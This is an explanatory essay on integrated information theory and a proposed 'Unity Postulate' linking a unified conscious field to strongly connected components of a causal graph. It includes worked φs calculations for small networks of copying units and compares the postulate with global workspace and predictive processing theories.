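# Integrated information theory and the Unity Postulate: strong connectivity as the boundary of a conscious field

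## What the Unity Postulate says

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness, in 2004. Its proponents start from features that every experience has and work out what a physical system, such as a brain, must be like to have experiences. One of those features is unity. A person who watches a street while hearing a song has a single experience that includes both. The Unity Postulate says that, among the parts of a brain or other system that support one unified experience, every part must be able to influence every other part within a short time. The philosopher Jonathon Sendall presented this claim as a commitment that IIT shares with several other theories in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2026; first version December 2025). IIT contains a close mathematical counterpart to the postulate.

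If the Unity Postulate is true, the wiring of a system limits how far one subject's experience can extend. That limit should be definite whether the system is a network of three units, a brain after a surgeon has cut the fibres between its halves, two brains joined by a cable, or a brain falling into a black hole.

### One experience, and where it stops

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) opens with Mary, a driver waiting at a red light while a line of protesters crosses the road. She runs her fingers over the warm steering wheel, hears *Goodnight Irene* on the radio and thinks that it is a good day. There is something it is like for her to see the protesters, something it is like to hear the song, and something further it is like to do both at once. Philosophers call this relation between experiences phenomenal unity, where "phenomenal" refers to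 how an experience feels to whoever has it. Mary's conscious field is everything she experiences at that moment, taken as a single whole.

Philosophers also use the word "unity" for relations that have less to do with feeling. Mary's experiences have access unity because the same systems in her can use both what she sees and what she hears to report or reason. They have objectual unity when she sees the colour, shape and motion of the car ahead as belonging to one car. A duplicate of Mary with all her abilities and no inner life would still have access unity but not phenomenal unity, which is the subject of the Unity Postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what unity is in terms of experience itself from the question of its physical correlates. The postulate addresses only the physical correlates, so a philosopher who thinks unity can't be analysed further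 can still accept it.

Any conscious field raises two problems. The binding problem is to explain what joins the field's contents. William James gave the classic illustration in 1890. If you tell each of twelve men one word of a sentence and crowd them together, nobody thinks the whole sentence. The boundary problem is to explain why an experience includes exactly these contents, and why exactly these physical parts support it. Nicholas Osborn (2026) describes it as the problem of what keeps one person's experience from extending to include someone else's.

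Gregg Rosenberg set out the boundary problem in 1998 as a difficulty for panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of the world have some form of experience. In *Causality and the Combination Problem*, Rosenberg (2012) describes two outcomes that a panpsychist has to avoid. If small experiences never combine, the world contains brief, simple feelings at its lowest level and no thinkers. If they combine freely, as waves and electric fields do, they may go on combining until only a single cosmic mind remains. Animal experience lies between these extremes, at the scale of activity in a brain. Rosenberg concludes that boundaries are harder to explain than combination. There are many rules in nature by which things merge, and once a theorist has picked one, there are almost as many ways to draw the edges of a subject as there are patterns of interaction to find in matter.

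The difficulty extends beyond panpsychism. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue that any theory with a mechanism for binding must explain what stops it. They divide this into five questions: why the edge of experience seems sharp; why smaller parts of a person are not subjects or, if they are, why a person's experience stays at the human scale; the same question for choirs and cities; why one person cannot enter another's experience; and how the edge stays roughly in place from one moment to the next. Any causal account must also answer their objection that if two things bind whenever one affects the other, everything ends up bound to everything else, because causal influence has no natural stopping place. A theorist then has to pick out a special kind of causal connection and justify choosing it. Osborn instead denies that experience has boundaries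 at all.

Sendall's postulate amounts to a proposal that the special kind of connection is one in which influence can return soon enough, so one-way influence does not count.

### Arrows, paths and components

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each part of a system and an arrow wherever one part can influence another. Consider a graph with five nodes, A to E. Arrows run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, forming a ring. Another arrow runs from C to D, and D and E have arrows to each other.

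A path is a route that follows the direction of the arrows. One path runs from A through B, C and D to E, so A can influence everything in the diagram. From E, the only other node a path can reach is D. A set of nodes is strongly connected if a path inside the set leads from every node to every other. The ring of A, B and C is strongly connected, and so is the pair D and E. The whole diagram is not, because no path leads from the pair back to the ring. A strongly connected component (SCC) is a strongly connected set that is not part of a larger one, so the ring and the pair are this graph's two SCCs.

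SCCs depend much more on the direction of arrows than on their number. Adding arrows from A, B and C to both D and E increases the traffic between the groups sixfold but leaves the components unchanged. Adding a single arrow from E to A, however faint, fuses all five nodes into one component. Every node also belongs to exactly one component, sometimes as its only member. The components of a graph therefore never overlap and together include every node, which will appeal to anyone who wants sharp boundaries around subjects.

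### The postulate and its conditions

Informally, the postulate holds that a conscious field is unified only if the physical parts that realise it can all influence one another, there and back, within a characteristic time. Formally, let τ be the integration window, which Sendall puts at 100 to 500 milliseconds for brains. Let G be the system's causal graph over that window, with an arrow from one part to another only if a signal can physically travel from the first to the second within τ. Then all the parts that realise one conscious field lie in a single strongly connected component (SCC) of G, and that component must be "functionally adequate".

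Lengthening the time window τ can add arrows to the graph but never remove any, so components merge as the window grows and break up as it shrinks. The same brain might form one component at 500 milliseconds and several at 20. Sendall treats τ as specific to a particular theory applied to a particular class of systems, not as a constant of nature. A dispute about where a field ends can turn into a dispute about the right value of τ.

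Strong connectivity over a window τ does not guarantee that a signal can make a round trip within τ. Suppose four relay stations form a ring, each takes 200 milliseconds to affect the next, and τ is 500 milliseconds. Each step takes less than τ, so the graph contains every arrow in the ring and the stations form one SCC, but a signal needs 800 milliseconds to return to its starting point. Sendall's revised paper requires the round trip to fit within the window. For each pair of parts, A and B, it takes the shortest time in which a signal can go from A to B and return. The largest of these times is the effective causal diameter, written Λ, and the condition is Λ ≤ τ. The relay ring fails this stricter test. If some pair has no return path, Λ is infinite, which is why an event horizon threatens the unity of a brain. The paper's earlier claim that the round-trip condition is equivalent to strong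 connectivity over τ is therefore not quite right. The round trip is the better reading, since the idea was always that the parts can affect one another and be affected in return within the window.

The postulate makes strong connectivity necessary for a unified field, but not sufficient. A thermostat, a heater and the air in a room form a loop in which each affects the others, but the postulate doesn't imply that the three together have a point of view. A strongly connected component must also be functionally adequate, and what makes it adequate depends on the theory of consciousness. Sendall writes this condition as a predicate, F, that each theory defines for itself. One theory may require a large amount of integrated information, and another a working broadcast system.

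This has an awkward consequence for the boundary problem, because loops extend beyond the skull. A driver's eyes affect her brain, her brain moves her hands, her hands turn the car, and the turn changes what reaches her eyes. All of this can happen in under half a second. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention driving and typing as such cases, and Sendall concedes that perception and action give a brain two-way links with its surroundings, which can make the edge of the component hard to identify. If the conscious field filled its component, the steering wheel would be part of the driver's mind, but the postulate only forbids the field from extending beyond the component.

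In the February 2026 revision, Sendall moves the boundary inward. He defines the "Reciprocal Coherence Kernel" as the smallest strongly connected structure that satisfies F. The formal definition says "component", which cannot be what he means, because components of one graph never contain one another and there would be nothing to minimise. His abstract says "subgraph", which makes sense, because one can keep removing parts for as long as the remainder still satisfies F. Several kernels can exist at once, and Sendall introduces an index that counts them. The graph alone therefore doesn't determine whether the edge of a field lies at a kernel, at the whole component or somewhere between. That requires a further rule, which IIT has.

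This condition is weak, but it is useful because it turns a felt property into a property of wiring that can be checked. Mary knows by introspection that her experience is unified, but introspection can't be used to check an unresponsive patient, an octopus or a machine. An experimenter can find out whether parts A and B can each affect the other within 300 milliseconds by stimulating each in turn and recording from the other. Once these influences are drawn as arrows in a graph, a computer can quickly sort even an enormous graph into its strongly connected components. One clear case of a single experience whose physical parts lay in different components would refute the postulate, although how to count experiences from outside is disputed, above all for patients with split brains. Any test also requires choosing the nodes, the time window, and how strong an influence must be to count as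 an arrow. Sendall leaves these choices to the theories, and proponents of IIT have tried to derive them.

### IIT's axioms and postulates

In integrated information theory (IIT), an axiom is a property of every conceivable experience, and a postulate is the corresponding property of the physical substrate, a set of units that one can observe and manipulate. The zeroth axiom is that experience exists, and its physical counterpart is cause–effect power, the capacity to be affected and to have effects. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) adds five more axioms and five more postulates. The examples below mostly follow *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025).

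| Name | Axiom: every experience is | Example | Postulate: the substrate must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | intrinsic; it exists for itself | the bedroom scene is there for the person who sees it | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | specific | it is this view of the bedroom and no other | be in a particular state and select a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | unitary | the left and right of the room come as one scene | select them as a whole, irreducible to separate subsets of units |
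| Exclusion | definite | the scene takes in the whole visual field and nothing behind the head | select them as exactly this set of units |
| Composition | structured | a hand rests on a book and belongs to a body | have subsets of units with causes and effects that can overlap |

To test an axiom, one tries to conceive of an experience that lacks the property. Tononi and Boly argue that someone who tries to imagine a flash and a bang as independent imagines either a single "flashbang" or two experiences, each of them a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives an older set of five axioms, in which intrinsicality was part of the existence axiom.

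None of the postulates, in either list, bears the name "unity". The nearest is integration, which the theory's own reference work, by Grasso, Juel and colleagues, in *Glossary of IIT Terms*, enters twice, once as an axiom and once as a postulate. That leaves three claims that are easy to run together:

- **The integration axiom:** experience is unitary. This is a claim about experience, and a person can check it by introspection.
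- **The integration postulate:** the substrate of an experience is irreducible. This is a claim about causal power, which IIT measures.
- **The Unity Postulate:** the parts of the substrate share one SCC. This is a claim about which parts can reach which.

IIT's proponents reach the integration postulate from the integration axiom by inference to a good explanation, not by deduction. If experience cannot be divided into separate experiences, they argue, a substrate that cannot be divided into separate causes would explain why. A critic can therefore accept the axiom and reject the postulate. The entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about existence. Epiphenomenalists, who think conscious states are real but have no effects, accept the axiom of existence and deny its physical counterpart.

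Strong connectivity follows mathematically from the integration postulate. To see whether a system is irreducible, IIT compares the intact system with versions in which some causal connections between its parts are cut. System integrated information, written φs, is the causal power that a system loses when it is cut at its weakest point, the minimum partition. If influence runs only one way between two components of a system, some cut between them removes no causal power, so φs is zero. IIT therefore requires the units of a conscious system to be strongly connected, and Sendall reads the theory correctly on this point. Even the older formulation, as summarized in the encyclopedia, comes close to his wording, since it requires every element of the system to be able to act on the rest and be acted on by it.

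The converse fails, because a strongly connected system can have a φs of zero. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, analyses rings of on/off units in which each unit copies the one before it, with some chance of error. Under the most recent refinement of the measure, φs is positive for a noisy ring. When the copying is perfect, the ring has the same connections, but φs is zero because the current state allows only one next state.

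IIT also does not draw the boundary at the edge of a strongly connected component (SCC). Its exclusion postulate requires that among overlapping candidate systems, only the one with the highest φs is a subject, which proponents call a complex. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three interconnected units, A, B and C. All three together have a φs of 0.13, which implies that they are strongly connected. A and B alone have a φs of 0.17, so they form the complex, and C is excluded even though it is in the same SCC. The Unity Postulate has no such rule, and most of the hard cases for IIT are ones where the exclusion postulate gives a surprising answer.

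IIT and Sendall's theory also treat time differently. IIT evaluates φs over a single update, a step in which all the units change state together. In a ring of three units, an influence needs three updates to return to where it began, yet Tanabe finds a positive φs from one update. IIT requires the arrows to form loops but doesn't limit how long an influence can take to go around them. Grasso and colleagues explain that IIT also determines the grain, meaning the size of the units and the length of the time steps, by finding the one at which φs is highest. Sendall's window is instead given by the theory and the class of systems under study.

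### Global workspace theory and predictive processing

Sendall attributes the commitment to two families of theory besides IIT. Both involve two-way interaction, but neither derives it from the unity of experience, which weakens his claim considerably.

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised modules that operate unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for a place in a workspace of limited capacity, and whatever wins is broadcast to all of them. According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), the theory concerns access consciousness, in which information is available for uses such as report and reasoning, and a place in the workspace is necessary for information to be conscious but may not be sufficient. A later version, the global neuronal workspace, adds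 "ignition", a burst of recurrent activity that drives the competition. The supporting evidence comes from brain imaging. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (2025) reports that consciously processed stimuli involve wide stretches of the brain, including frontal and parietal areas, with recurrent signalling between them, while the response to unconscious stimuli is local and brief.

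The theory's causal graph does contain a strongly connected component (SCC), because each module sends arrows to the workspace when it competes and receives arrows from it during broadcast. But the component includes the losing modules as well as the winner, and the losers' contents are unconscious. On this theory, contents are conscious if they gain the workspace, and the SCC is the same whichever contents do. A module that only receives broadcasts, such as one that turns them into movement and sends nothing back, falls outside the component even though it uses conscious contents. So the theory formally meets Sendall's condition but explains consciousness by something other than strong connectivity.

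The unity that global workspace theory describes is primarily access unity. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network of two outlying neurons attached to a small recurrent workspace that meets the theory's functional criteria. On a cautious interpretation, the theory covers only healthy adult humans and so doesn't apply to the network. On an ambitious interpretation, meeting the criteria is evidence that the network is conscious, though Stanislas Dehaene and other leading proponents have offered a functional definition of consciousness that leaves phenomenal consciousness open. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) connects broadcasting with what consciousness does, and proposes that a different loop, a self-referential form of feedback control, generates it.

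Sendall could reply that global workspace theory has a more physical reading. Most people read the theory as describing an algorithm in which processors compete to pass information through a bottleneck and the selected information is broadcast. On that reading, any machine that ran the algorithm would satisfy the theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) supports the physical reading by pointing out that in the brain the competition is a physical struggle between coalitions of neurons that inhibit one another, and that ignition is a distinctive physical event. If the theory depends on those causal facts, reciprocal influence is central to it and Sendall has a case. If it depends only on the algorithm, reciprocal influence is just part of how brains happen to run it. Proponents have not agreed on which reading is right.

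Predictive processing, the view that the brain is a hierarchical model that constantly predicts its own inputs, can be read in the same two ways. Each level sends predictions to the level below, which sends back prediction errors. Because neighbouring levels are connected in both directions, the whole hierarchy is strongly connected, so Sendall is right about the wiring. But the purpose of these signals is inference, with the errors used to correct the model. The theory doesn't distinguish conscious levels from unconscious ones, or explain why the conscious levels should make up one experience.

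Tanabe's calculations show that networks with identical predictions can differ in integration. The calculations compare two networks of three on/off units, in which each unit copies one other unit, or itself, correctly three times in four. In one network the units form a ring. In the other, two units copy each other and the third copies only itself. If every unit starts on, each will be on at the next step with probability 0.75, whichever unit it copies, so the two networks give identical probabilities for every possible next state. They also have the same expected free energy, about 0.57 bits. Active inference, the branch of this tradition concerned with action, uses this quantity to score possible futures against an agent's preferences. Yet φs is about 0.49 for the ring and zero for the other network taken as a whole, since its three units do not form one SCC. IIT therefore has to distinguish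 the two networks, while a theory that located consciousness in the predictions or the score would have to treat them alike.

Tanabe notes that this result covers only one step from one starting state, with all three units on. If only the self-copying unit starts on, the networks' predictions differ, because the ring tends to pass the activity along while the other network tends to keep it where it is. A predictive theory that could represent what happens under every intervention would recover the wiring. But the commitment to loops would then come from what the theorist adds about causal structure, not from the idea of prediction.

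Higher-order theories, by contrast, do not obviously need loops. They hold that a mental state is conscious when the subject has a further state that represents it. Sendall argues that they too are vulnerable to one-way boundaries, since the higher-order mechanism must receive information about the states it represents. But this requires only a connection from the lower states to the higher-order mechanism. If information could flow only in that direction, the representation would remain possible without strong connectivity, and a higher-order theorist could still describe one unified field whose parts lie in different strongly connected components.

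## Three-unit networks: how integrated information depends on loops

Unlike the higher-order theories, IIT requires loops. Its measure, φs, compares a system with a copy in which some connections carry only noise. Unless every unit can reach every other through the system's connections, some possible connections can always be replaced with noise without making a difference, so φs is zero. Three units are enough to show the whole calculation. Tanabe's two networks are good examples because they give the same predictions when every unit is on, so any difference in their scores comes from the wiring.

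In the ring, A sends its state to B, B to C, and C back to A. In the second network, A and B copy each other and C copies itself. The reliability of the copying, η, is again 0.75. There are six networks in which every unit copies exactly one unit and is copied by exactly one. Two are rings running in opposite directions, three consist of a pair and a lone unit, and in the last every unit copies itself. Tanabe calculated φs for all six and found it was above zero only for the two rings.

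### From probabilities to a score

The calculation starts from the network's current state, here all three units on, and measures how much that state changes the probability of the next one. Each unit will be on at the next step with probability 0.75, so the probability that all three will be on, called the intact probability, is 0.75³, or 0.422. The unconstrained probability is the chance of the same outcome when the network starts in a random state, and it equals 0.125. Starting with all three units on therefore makes that outcome about 3.4 times as likely as starting in a random state does.

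IIT takes the logarithm of that ratio, to base 2, and multiplies it by the intact probability:

0.422 × log₂(0.422 / 0.125) = 0.740

The score is measured in "ibits", or intrinsic bits. Multiplying by the probability penalises a state that spreads its influence over many outcomes. The theorist repeats the calculation for all eight possible next states, and the one with the highest score is the effect that the current state specifies. A next state with exactly one unit off scores 0.024, and those with more units off have negative scores, so the specified effect is that all three units are on.

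The same procedure identifies the cause of the present state. For each of the eight possible past states, the theorist calculates how much it would raise the probability of the present state, and weights the result by the probability that this past state came before, assuming all eight were equally likely to begin with. In a ring of copying units, the backward values equal the forward ones, and the specified cause is again that all three units were on.

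A third probability comes from cutting connections. In IIT, cutting a connection means that the receiving unit sees a coin flip in place of the sender's real state, while the sender's other connections go on working. A copying unit that sees a coin flip will be on half the time. Cutting one link of the ring therefore lowers the probability of the specified effect to 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.281. This is the partitioned probability, and the loss is

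0.422 × log₂(0.422 / 0.281) = 0.247

Each further link that the cut severs costs another 0.247, up to 0.740 for all three.

### Which cut counts

Under what Albantakis and colleagues call the principle of minimal existence, nothing exists more than the least it exists. A system is therefore one thing only to the degree that its weakest division allows, so the theorist has to check every way of dividing it. A permitted cut sorts the units into two or more parts and severs the inputs, the outputs or both for each part. Three units allow 22 distinct cuts.

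Before comparing the losses, the theory divides each one by the number of connections that the cut would sever if every unit were connected to every other. Taken literally, the principle would skip this step and pick the smallest loss, 0.247. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) proved in *System Integrated Information* that the divisor is the largest loss, in bits, that the cut could cause in any network, because a unit can lose at most m bits when coin flips replace m of its inputs. Without the division, the search would tend to cut single units off the edge of a system and miss a thin bridge between two large halves.

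For the ring, the main kinds of cut compare as follows.

| Cut | Real links severed | Possible links severed | Loss | Loss per possible link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's outputs | 1 | 2 | 0.247 | 0.123 |
| A's inputs and outputs | 2 | 4 | 0.494 | 0.123 |
| Everything except the link from A to B | 2 | 5 | 0.494 | 0.099 |
| Everything | 3 | 6 | 0.740 | 0.123 |

The minimum partition is the cut that leaves one link working, because it has the lowest relative loss. The score is the loss across this cut before normalization, 0.494. Tanabe proved that the minimum partition of any larger ring of this kind also severs exactly two real links, and checked the proof by listing every cut for rings of up to eight units.

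Because a system must have both a cause and an effect within itself, φs is the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses. The two are equal in the ring but can differ in other networks. Marshall and colleagues describe a fully reliable network of four units, each following its own rule, whose current state specifies 4 ibits about its cause and 4 about its effect. If one unit instead follows the same rule as another, two different pasts could have led to the present state, and the values fall to 1.5 ibits for the cause and 3 for the effect. The network's φs can then be at most 1.5 ibits.

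In the second network, the intact probability is 0.422, as in the ring. No connections run between the pair and the lone unit C, so partitioning the network between them leaves the probability at 0.422. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is therefore zero, and so is φs for the whole network.

The parts of this network have higher φs than the whole. Taken alone, the pair stays on with probability 0.5625, against 0.25 by chance. Cutting both of its links loses 0.658, so its φs is 0.658. The lone unit's φs is 0.415. According to IIT, this network contains two separate subjects and no subject made of all three units. In the ring, no smaller set has any φs, so the three units form a complex even though their φs is lower than the pair's.

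The pair's score depends on how IIT breaks ties. Cutting one of its links loses 0.329 out of a possible 1, and cutting both loses 0.658 out of a possible 2, so the two cuts tie in relative terms. IIT chooses the cut with the larger loss, which gives the pair a score of 0.658. If it chose the smaller, the pair would score 0.329 and the ring of three would outrank it. The zero score of a network without loops depends on neither the tie-breaking rule nor the division by possible links, because a loss of zero stays zero under any scaling. Rankings among systems with loops are more sensitive to these choices, and IIT uses rankings to decide where one subject ends.

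### What perfect reliability costs

For a ring of n units, with n at least 2, Tanabe derived an exact formula:

φs = min{2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η}

The first term is the loss from cutting two links. The second comes from a refinement that Mayner, Marshall and Tononi added to the theory in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025, published in a journal in 2026). Under the refinement, a system's current state must make one particular next state more likely than chance, which they call specification, and must also leave other next states open, which they call differentiation. Differentiation equals the negative logarithm of the specified state's probability, so it is zero when the outcome is certain. By the principle of minimal existence, φs can't exceed the smaller of specification and differentiation.

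At a reliability of 0.75, the ring's differentiation is 1.245, above the 0.494 lost to the cut, so the new requirement doesn't change the score. At 0.9, differentiation is the smaller quantity and determines the score. A ring of three loses 1.236 from the cut and has a differentiation of 0.456, while a ring of two loses 1.374 and has a differentiation of 0.304.

| Reliability | One unit copying itself | Ring of two | Ring of three |
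|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.415 | 0.658 | 0.494 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.304 | 0.456 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score, and the reliability that gives it | 0.427 at 0.744 | 0.747 at 0.772 | 0.822 at 0.827 |

The pair scores higher than the ring of three until reliability reaches about 0.79, where the order reverses. Without the refinement, the pair would score higher at every reliability short of certainty, where both would score 2. With the refinement, longer rings do better once the links are good, because small uncertainties accumulate around the loop. In a very long ring at its best setting, each link is almost certain to work, yet the chance that every unit behaves as expected is about one half. As rings get longer, their best score approaches 1 ibit without reaching it.

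Mayner, Marshall and Tononi justify the change with the example of a single unit that always keeps its present state. An experimenter can set the unit to on and then to off, and learn that it copies itself. But when left alone, a unit that is on can only stay on. They conclude that, from its own standpoint, the unit makes no difference to itself. Since IIT defines existence from the system's own standpoint, they count the unit's causal power as zero.

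This argument is insufficient because the specification term still compares the present state with an average over every possible state, including those that the system is not in. A critic can ask why those states are relevant there but irrelevant to whether the system makes a difference at all. A defender can reply that the two terms measure separate things, how much the current state achieves and what it leaves open, and that a subject has to pass both tests. The disagreement is over whether a difference that appears only under intervention belongs to the system or to whoever intervenes.

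The refinement also changes the scores of some of the theory's own examples. Albantakis and colleagues describe three networks of three fully reliable units, each of which counts eight coins and then opens a gate. Two of the networks scored a φs of 2. The third scored zero because unit A could affect units B and C but they could not affect A. Under the refinement, all three score zero when analysed unit by unit. The first two still have loops but lack noise. Whether real brains have enough noise is a separate question. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi mention three possible sources: quantum chance, fluctuations from outside the system, and the detail lost when many small units are treated as one large one. The last depends on the choice of units.

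### Why a network without a shared loop scores zero

The second network's integrated information is zero because the network is not strongly connected. The same holds for any directed graph that is not strongly connected, by a theorem that Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) state in *PyPhi*, a paper on the software that the theory's proponents use for these calculations. The proof takes six steps.

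1. In a network that is not strongly connected, there are two units, u and v, such that no path of arrows leads from u to v.
2. Collect u and every unit that a path from u can reach, and call this set R. Since v is not in R, both R and the remainder contain at least one unit.
3. No arrow leads out of R. If one did, the unit at its far end would be reachable from u, and so would already be in R.
4. Cut all the possible connections from R to the remainder. The rules permit this cut, and it severs no real connection.
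5. Every unit therefore behaves exactly as it did before. No probability changes, and the loss is zero.
6. Integrated information is the loss at the weakest division, and this division loses nothing.

The printed proof has a small gap at its second step, which starts from one strongly connected component and separates out the components to which it has no direct arrow. Suppose component 1 has an arrow to component 2, which has an arrow to component 3. The step then puts components 2 and 3 on opposite sides, even though an arrow runs from 2 to 3. Collecting every component reachable from the starting one, as above, closes the gap, and the theorem still holds.

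The 2017 paper proves the result for an older measure, Φ in IIT 3.0, which compares the whole structure of causes and effects before and after a cut. Here the structures are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Albantakis and colleagues say briefly that their definition of the minimum partition in IIT 4.0 ensures the same result. This holds because a loss of zero is still zero after division by the number of possible connections, so the zero-loss cut remains the weakest. In the published formulas, however, a loss can be negative if noise makes the specified state more likely than the real input did. A cut with a negative loss could then become the minimum partition, but the system would still have no positive score.

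The theorem also saves much computation, because the software first checks a network's connections and discards any candidate system that is not strongly connected. The full calculation grows so quickly with the number of units that in 2017 it was practical only for networks of about 10 to 12 units. For a ring of logic gates with connections running both ways, it took about a second with three gates and two and three quarter hours with seven. For large networks, the test for strong connectivity is often the only part of IIT that anyone can apply exactly.

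### When one-way cuts entered the theory

The proof works because IIT allows a cut that severs connections in just one direction. Early versions of the theory did not allow such cuts. The measure used then, which Epasto and Nardelli (2010) describe in full in *On a model for integrated information*, is the information that a system's present state gives about its previous state, minus the information that each part gives about its own previous state. They proved that this measure is zero for a system made of two independent subsets, with no influence in either direction, but the result does not extend to systems with influence in one direction.

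In a system of two units, A flips a coin at every step and B perfectly copies A. B's present state reveals what A was a step ago, which is 1 bit of information about the system's past. Neither unit's present state reveals anything about its own past. The old measure therefore gives the pair a score of 1 bit, although nothing that happens in B can affect A. A proponent of that version of the theory could have accepted one subject spread over two strongly connected components.

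IIT 3.0 introduced one-way cuts in 2014, and Albantakis and colleagues kept them in IIT 4.0. The 2017 paper gives an example from the 3.0 period, in which the weakest cut through a network of three logic gates blocks influence from A and B to C but not in the other direction. Marshall and colleagues explain why the cuts are one-way. If one part of a system receives signals from the rest but sends none back, cutting all the connections between them would change the part's behaviour, and the system would look irreducible. Cutting only the part's outputs changes nothing, because it has none, which shows that the part has no role in determining what the rest will do next.

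That reasoning already assumes that a genuine part must both affect the rest and be affected by it, which is very close to the Unity Postulate. The theorem is sound graph theory, but it gives the postulate little independent support because IIT's proponents built this requirement into their choice of permitted cuts. Someone who thinks an area that only receives input could belong to a conscious field would reject one-way cuts, and with them the theorem's application to consciousness. Support for the postulate has to come from the claim that a unified experience needs its parts to influence one another, which the proponents defend as a good explanation of unity.

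### What IIT adds to the Unity Postulate

If we assume one-way cuts, IIT implies the Unity Postulate. Every complex has a φs above zero, so by the theorem it is strongly connected, and a strongly connected set lies inside a single strongly connected component (SCC) of any larger graph. The parts that support one conscious field therefore share an SCC, as Sendall claims. The Unity Postulate does not imply IIT, for several reasons.

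IIT requires the loops to run through the complex's own members. In the ring of three, A and B share an SCC because A reaches B directly and B reaches A through C. The postulate's shared-membership condition therefore allows A and B to support a conscious field together while C only relays a signal, but IIT does not. Evaluating A and B as a candidate system makes C a background condition, which influences the system from outside. That leaves only the arrow from A to B, so the system's φs is zero. Sendall's later notion of a kernel, the smallest strongly connected structure that a given theory accepts, is closer to IIT on this point. But if an arrow in his graph can represent a signal relayed by a third party, B has an arrow to A and the pair still qualifies.

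IIT also requires some noise, because a ring with perfectly reliable links has zero integrated information even though it meets any condition on wiring. The exclusion postulate then rules out strongly connected sets that overlap a set with higher integrated information. Whether the postulate is justified is a separate question, which becomes important when two brains share a connection.

Unlike the round-trip version of the Unity Postulate, IIT sets no limit on how long a round trip takes. Consider a ring of a hundred units that update every 10 milliseconds, each with a reliability of about 0.993. By Tanabe's formula it scores just under 1 ibit, and since it has no smaller loops, all hundred units form one complex. A signal takes one second to go round, twice the longest integration window that Sendall gives for brains. Unless a description with other units or time steps gives a higher φs,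 the ring is a subject under IIT but not under the round-trip version. IIT therefore implies the postulate as a claim about strong connectivity, but not in its round-trip form.

Albantakis and colleagues use φs to determine which set of units is a subject and a different quantity, Φ, to measure how much experience it has, so a high φs does not mean a rich experience. Φ adds up the causes and effects that the subject's subsets specify. In their comparison of two six-unit networks, a ring has a φs of 1.74 and a Φ of 7.65, while a lattice with many varied connections has a Φ of 6,747. A ring is about the simplest kind of subject that the theory recognises. The refinement would cut the six-unit ring's φs from 1.74 to about 0.16, because its links are more than 98 per cent reliable, but the ring would still be a complex, since none of its smaller subsets contains a loop.

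### Two rings with a link between them

Joining two rings shows how far the component and the complex can differ. The first ring runs from A to B to C and back to A, and the second from D to E to F and back to D. All six units are on, and each copies the unit before it with a reliability of 0.75. A weak link from C to D makes D copy C instead of F one time in ten. Influence can pass from the first ring to the second but not back, so the six units form two SCCs, and by the theorem the whole has a score of zero.

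Adding an equally weak link from F to A creates a loop through all six units, so they form one SCC. The first ring, the second ring and the whole network are the only strongly connected sets, so only they can score above zero.

| Candidate system | No link | Link from C to D only | Links both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ring | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Second ring | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All six units | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |

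The return link merges the two rings into one strongly connected component, but the integrated information of all six units together is less than a twentieth of each ring's. Both rings therefore remain complexes, and IIT's exclusion postulate rules out the six-unit set. The Unity Postulate now allows a single field to extend over all six units, which it prohibited without the return link, while the boundaries under IIT stay the same.

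The links between the rings have to become quite strong before the result changes. If A and D each copy their own ring half the time and the other ring half the time, each ring scores about 0.10 and the whole about 0.08. The set of six scores higher than either ring only when the outside signal becomes slightly stronger than the internal one, at which point the network is more like one ring of six than two rings of three.

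### Fault lines

Proponents of IIT use the term "fault line" for a partition between parts that interact weakly or in only one direction. Marshall and colleagues measure the effect of fault lines in four-unit networks with every unit off. Each unit sums weighted inputs from itself and the others. The weights arriving at any unit sum to 1, so the networks differ only in how they distribute the weights. To separate the effect of wiring from that of noise, they report φs as a share of the intrinsic information, which is the information the system's state specifies about its cause and effect before any cut.

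The weights in their first network form a symmetrical pattern with no obvious weak point. Its φs is 0.339, or 48.1 per cent of the intrinsic information. In the second, connections among three of the units have weight 0.3, and those to and from the fourth have weight 0.2. This small difference makes the fourth unit a weak point, and φs drops to 0.063, or 10.0 per cent. The minimum partition cuts only the fourth unit's outputs. The third network consists of two pairs, with weights of 0.4 inside each pair and 0.15 between them. Its φs is 0.148, or 21.2 per cent, and its minimum partition cuts the connections between the pairs in both directions. All three networks are strongly connected, and the Unity Postulate treats them alike.

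The same paper identifies the complexes in a larger network of eight units. All the units are linked in both directions, so they form one SCC, but many of the links are very weak. Five units form a tight cluster, two form a strongly linked pair, and the last gets most of its input from itself. The network splits into these three complexes, with scores of 0.12 for the cluster, 0.06 for the pair and 0.49 for the single unit. Exclusion allows all three because they don't overlap. These figures predate the refinement, which lowers the scores of small, reliable systems.

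Marshall and colleagues then build up the cluster one unit at a time. Intrinsic information rises with each addition, but φs stays low for sets of one to four units because the newest unit can always be cut off without severing a strong connection. The fifth unit closes the strong loop, and φs jumps. Adding any of the remaining three units creates a new weak point where the set can be divided, and φs drops again. The cluster's boundary therefore lies where the strong loop closes, well inside the component's edge.

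Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit network in which a set of four units has a φs of 0.15 and all six together have only slightly less. They accept that an outside observer would find the six nearly as well integrated as the four. Under IIT, however, the four form a subject that excludes the other two, so a small change in one connection could add two units to a subject or remove them.

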